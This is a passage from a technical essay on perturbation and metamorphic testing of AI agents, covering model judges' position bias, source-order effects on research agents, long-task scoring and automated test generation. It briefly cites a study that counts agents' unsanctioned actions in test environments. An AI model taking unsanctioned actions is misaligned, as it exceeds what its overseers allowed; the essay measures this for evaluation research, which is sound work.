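Another substitute is to have a language model judge grade each result against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. The judge's input shouldn't reveal which version of the environment a result came from. This is the most flexible option and often the only affordable one, but the judge's own behaviour also has hidden dependencies.

*Tampered ML* (2026) asked model judges to choose between original machine-learning research and a copy with a planted flaw. They often chose the original when it appeared in one position but not in the other. A second model then examined the explanations for the correct choices in these cases. For the more capable judges, over 86% of the explanations identified the planted flaw, so these judges could see the problem and still chose the flawed work when the order changed. A sensible minimum is to run every comparison in both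 orders and treat a disagreement as a tie.

A judge's bias mostly cancels out in a perturbation test if it affects both versions equally, but not if it interacts with the change. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that several judges declared a tie between identical plain texts in either order, but that order affected their choices when only one of the texts displayed citations. If reordering the sources makes an agent cite more of them, a judge that favours citations would rate the research higher even if the conclusions were no better.

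Judges also add noise. When *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) graded the same recorded runs of Kimi 2.6 three times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points, compared with 0.70 points across three sets of fresh runs. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, but much of the apparent variation between runs may have come from the judge. Grading each report several times takes far less compute than running the agent again.

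### Narrow properties

A tester can often check one property that any good result should have instead of judging the whole result. "Build a REST API" is an open-ended request, but whether the finished service rejects a caller without credentials has a yes-or-no answer. *Propensity Inference* took this approach by counting one kind of unsanctioned action in each environment. For a research agent, the property might be that every cited page exists and supports the sentence that cites it. For an agent that runs a shop, it might be that no customer pays more than the advertised price.

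Narrow properties are the best of the four substitutes because they allow the same statistics as a booking task. But they cover only part of a report's quality, since a report can have real citations and still reach a foolish conclusion. Measuring a property of the process is riskier than measuring a property of the result, because a tester can record an improvement in the process while the result gets worse. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) found that some instructions made agents open more of the evidence against a false hypothesis, yet their answers became less accurate.

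### The same sources in a different order

Suppose a research agent receives a folder of 20 studies on whether a training programme reduces accidents at work. One version of the folder lists the favourable studies first, and the other lists the unfavourable ones first. The agent is told in its instructions that the order is random. Its report may vary each time, with different headings and examples, but the agent should not reverse its conclusion.

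To make this testable, the tester requires the agent to end with one of three statements: the programme reduces accidents, it doesn't, or the evidence is unclear. A person reads a sample of the reports to check that the text agrees with the final statement. The tester repeats the experiment with 108 different questions and counts the changes in each direction, without having to decide which reports are right. In an invented result, the conclusion is more favourable in 13 cases and less favourable in 2 when the favourable studies come first. This is the same split as in the earlier example of McNemar's test, and chance alone would rarely produce it.

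The relation holds only if the evidence clearly favours one conclusion, since a fair reader could reach either conclusion from a balanced set. The order of the sources must also carry no information, unlike the order of a normal page of search results. Saving the sources in advance also helps. In *TaxoBench* (2026), where models organise research papers into a hierarchy, one quality score had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 points across repeated runs when the papers were fixed. The scores varied more when the agents had to find papers themselves.

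The test also needs a sensitivity relation, because an agent that always writes "the evidence is unclear" would never reverse its conclusion. In a third version, the tester could change the results of the largest studies so that the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The agent's conclusion should then change too.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, ran a small version of the experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, summarised 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with the articles in each set presented in all six orders. The summaries were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but order had no significant effect on a measure of factual consistency. Under the relation above, this shift in emphasis would be acceptable unless it changed the conclusion. A company that promises balanced summaries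 might want a stricter relation.

Xiao and Yu found much larger effects on answers when they changed the order of search results. Ten models searched small collections of documents about fictional people and events. The first page of results held one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that was neutral. Putting the misleading document first instead of the correct one raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to draw a conclusion. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the researchers detected an order effect in only one of them.

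Order seems to matter mainly when it influences what an agent reads. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the correct document, but gave it in 43% of the 142 trials in which it did not. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the correct document, so reading more would not have been enough for every model. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that longer explicit reasoning reduces the effect of order when a model answers from several documents.

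The agents in this experiment could make only three tool calls, and a typical document had 17 or 18 words. An agent with several hours could read everything, so the effect may be smaller in real research. GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials, which partly explains why its effect was the smallest of the nine.

### What longer tasks add

Li and colleagues ran each model three times on each of their 36 tasks, for 756 runs in total. A program scored each result from 0 to 1 against a weak starting solution and an expert's solution. The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 on the average of the three runs, but by only 0.122 on the best of the three. The weaker models could often produce good work, but less reliably.

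On open-ended tasks, a perturbation test needs to compare average results rather than best results. When Li and colleagues moved GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code from a shared harness to the ones designed for them, the results became more consistent but the best scores hardly changed, so comparing only the best runs would have missed the benefit.

Measurements taken during the run can reveal differences that don't show up in the final score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal final scores, 0.663 and 0.652. GPT-5.5 was better at turning its ideas into working code (0.958 against 0.889), while Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks (0.920 against 0.858). The researchers calculated these scores from test results and logs using fixed rules, without a model judge. If a perturbation made an agent write more broken code but recover faster, the final score might not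 change, but the effect could still appear in measures like these.

*Fork-and-Flush* includes something close to a perturbation test on long tasks. Cai and colleagues periodically cleared the agent's chat history but kept all its files. On 11 tasks, this raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55 with the same budget. The old conversation had apparently been hurting the agent's performance, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was its content or its length.

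Xiao and Yu's short tasks help separate these explanations. They gave some agents a history of ten failed steps and others a neutral history with the same structure and length. The failed steps made agents less likely to switch to a productive strategy in eight of the nine models, by 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and by 3.6 to 17.4 points for the other seven. The content of the history therefore matters as well as its length, at least in these small searches. Their experiment isolates a cause, while the other study shows that clearing the history improves real results.

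The environment can also change during a long task. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice. In each of 256 episodes, an agent chose between four levels of intervention in a setting such as cybersecurity or healthcare. A hidden rule determined the best choice, and the agent could try out cases to learn it. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. One factor stopped mattering, another started to matter, and a third began to count in the opposite direction.

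Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100. The researchers also asked the agents to describe the rule before and after the change. For identifying what had changed, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63.7 out of 100, GPT-6 Sol scored 47.6, and four of the eight models scored less than 14. Without the change, the models' main score was 6.2 points higher on average, though GPT-6 Sol's was almost the same.

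A test that finds no effect is hard to interpret, because the agent may be sensibly ignoring an incidental feature or may have failed to notice a change it should have acted on. The episodes in *AdaExploreBench* were short and had exact scores, so the study can't show how often agents miss changes over weeks of work.

The tasks that METR uses to track AI progress show how quickly agents outgrow their tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers, and warned that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. If an agent succeeds at nearly every available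 task, researchers will not detect the effect of a perturbation that hurts its performance only near the limit of its ability.

### Automating the relations

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool that Terragni's group used to produce its roughly 560,000 metamorphic tests. A user supplies texts, a task and a list of relations, and the tool generates and runs the tests. In one example, adding a few spaces to a question about glaciers changed GPT-4o's answer from "unknown", which was correct, to "cirque". The tool makes simple changes with ordinary code and uses a language model for paraphrases and similar changes. By default this is the model under test, which may produce wording that it handles well.

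The group's 18% violation rate implies about 100,000 violations. If the sample checked by hand was typical, around 38,000 of them were false alarms. The false alarm rate varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, so a team can save a lot of work by first checking a small sample for each relation and dropping the relations with the highest rates.

False alarms take far longer to rule out in open-ended work. A person can compare two short answers in seconds, but the reports in Pykälä and Kaski's study had a median length of about 5,300 words, and reading two of that length at 250 words a minute takes over 40 minutes.

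A search algorithm can look for groups of relations that expose many failures and use few tokens. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) compared four such algorithms on short text tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old. To discourage unfair changes, the researchers multiplied the failure rate by the similarity between the original and altered texts. In one of their illustrations, a mild change with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. A change that garbles the text has a higher failure rate, 0.68, but scores only 0.07 because its similarity is 0.11.

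The algorithm that found the best groups also needed the most computation. In the searches, replacing letters with lookalike characters and words with synonyms seemed especially effective across tasks. But finding out which relations work requires running the model. Trying 50 relations on 20 long tasks would take 1,000 changed runs and 20 original ones, which would cost $51,000 at $50 a run. Confirming the results on fresh tasks would cost more.

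Language models can also propose relations from documentation or code, as Zheng and colleagues found in their survey of 93 studies. This work is at an early stage for agents. Terragni lists new relations for agentic systems among the open problems and suggests one such relation: under well-defined conditions, changing the order in which a program calls its agents should not change the final answer.

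### Automating the environments

Generating more relations doesn't help much if there are too few environments to apply them to. The UK AI Security Institute reported that building environments was its main bottleneck, and its 628,653 runs in *Propensity Inference* used only 11 environments. Running agents is easy to automate, but it still takes skilled people to design a believable workplace with tools that respond properly and a reliable way to score behaviour.

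*AdaExploreBench* shows how far automation can go when tasks have a simple structure. A language model helped to write the scenarios and the lists of relevant and irrelevant factors, starting from templates for four industries. Ordinary code then created the hidden rules, checked that each episode could be solved in a sensible way and calculated the score. A model reviewed the episodes for realism, and people also assessed the generated material. This works because every episode is a choice between four actions with a known best answer, a structure that a research project or a business lacks.

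A more flexible approach is to have a model simulate the environment while the agent works, as Souly and colleagues did. This saves engineers from building every tool, but it can confound perturbation tests. If the tester renames a folder from "project" to "poc", the simulating model also receives the new name and may generate rougher code or more careless colleagues to match. The agent would then face several changes at once, and the tester could mistake the simulator's sensitivity to the name for the agent's.

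One remedy is to hide the changed feature from the simulator, for example by translating "poc" back to "project" in everything the simulator receives. Another is to save the simulator's replies and reuse them whenever the agent makes the same call in the other version. The tester can also send the simulator a fixed series of calls under both names and compare the replies. None of these is difficult, but a simulator has many chances to contradict itself over a long run, so ordinary files and programs are still preferable where practical.

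### Many short tests and few long ones

The largest numbers in this field come from brief tasks, as the table shows.

| Study | Amount of testing | A single test | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 561,267 tests | Short language questions | Comparison of answers |
| Xu and colleagues | 30,300 tests for each of six models | Questions about images from a recorded run | Consistency between answers |
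| Xiao and Yu | 1,000 fictional collections of documents | A search with 3 to 12 tool calls | Known answers |
| Wang and colleagues | 256 episodes | A series of choices between four actions | Known best choices |
| Li and colleagues | 756 runs on 36 tasks | 2 to 12 hours of AI research | Automatic score |
| Cai and colleagues | 13 tasks, with several runs of each | Hours to days of research or engineering | Automatic score |

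*MetaSpace* drew its 30,300 tests from 158 recorded runs, about 190 from each, so they provide much less independent information than 30,300 separate runs would. The models answered questions about those runs instead of carrying out the tasks themselves.

The direct tests on long work described here were all scored automatically. One, in *Fork-and-Flush*, cleared the chat history. In another, Li and colleagues gave agents experience from earlier tasks, which raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. The gain is large enough to be interesting, but the drop could easily be chance, given three runs per task. Both experiments changed a large block of text at once, so we can't tell which part of it mattered.

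Xiao and Yu describe FORGE, one of the closest examples for work without an automatic score. It keeps the research plan fixed and varies the amount of evidence inserted into a research agent's material, to separate the evidence's effect on the final report from the plan's. The same design would suit smaller changes, such as reordering the sources or renaming a folder.

A team that needs an answer now can combine the two kinds of test. Short tasks are cheap enough that the team can use them to screen many features and separate causes, as in the experiment with failed steps. It can then test the one or two features with the largest effects on a few dozen long tasks, using a narrow property chosen in advance. This can detect an effect of about 30 points for a few thousand dollars. It can't rule out an effect of 10 points, or a dependency that appears only after days of work, which the short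 tasks would miss.
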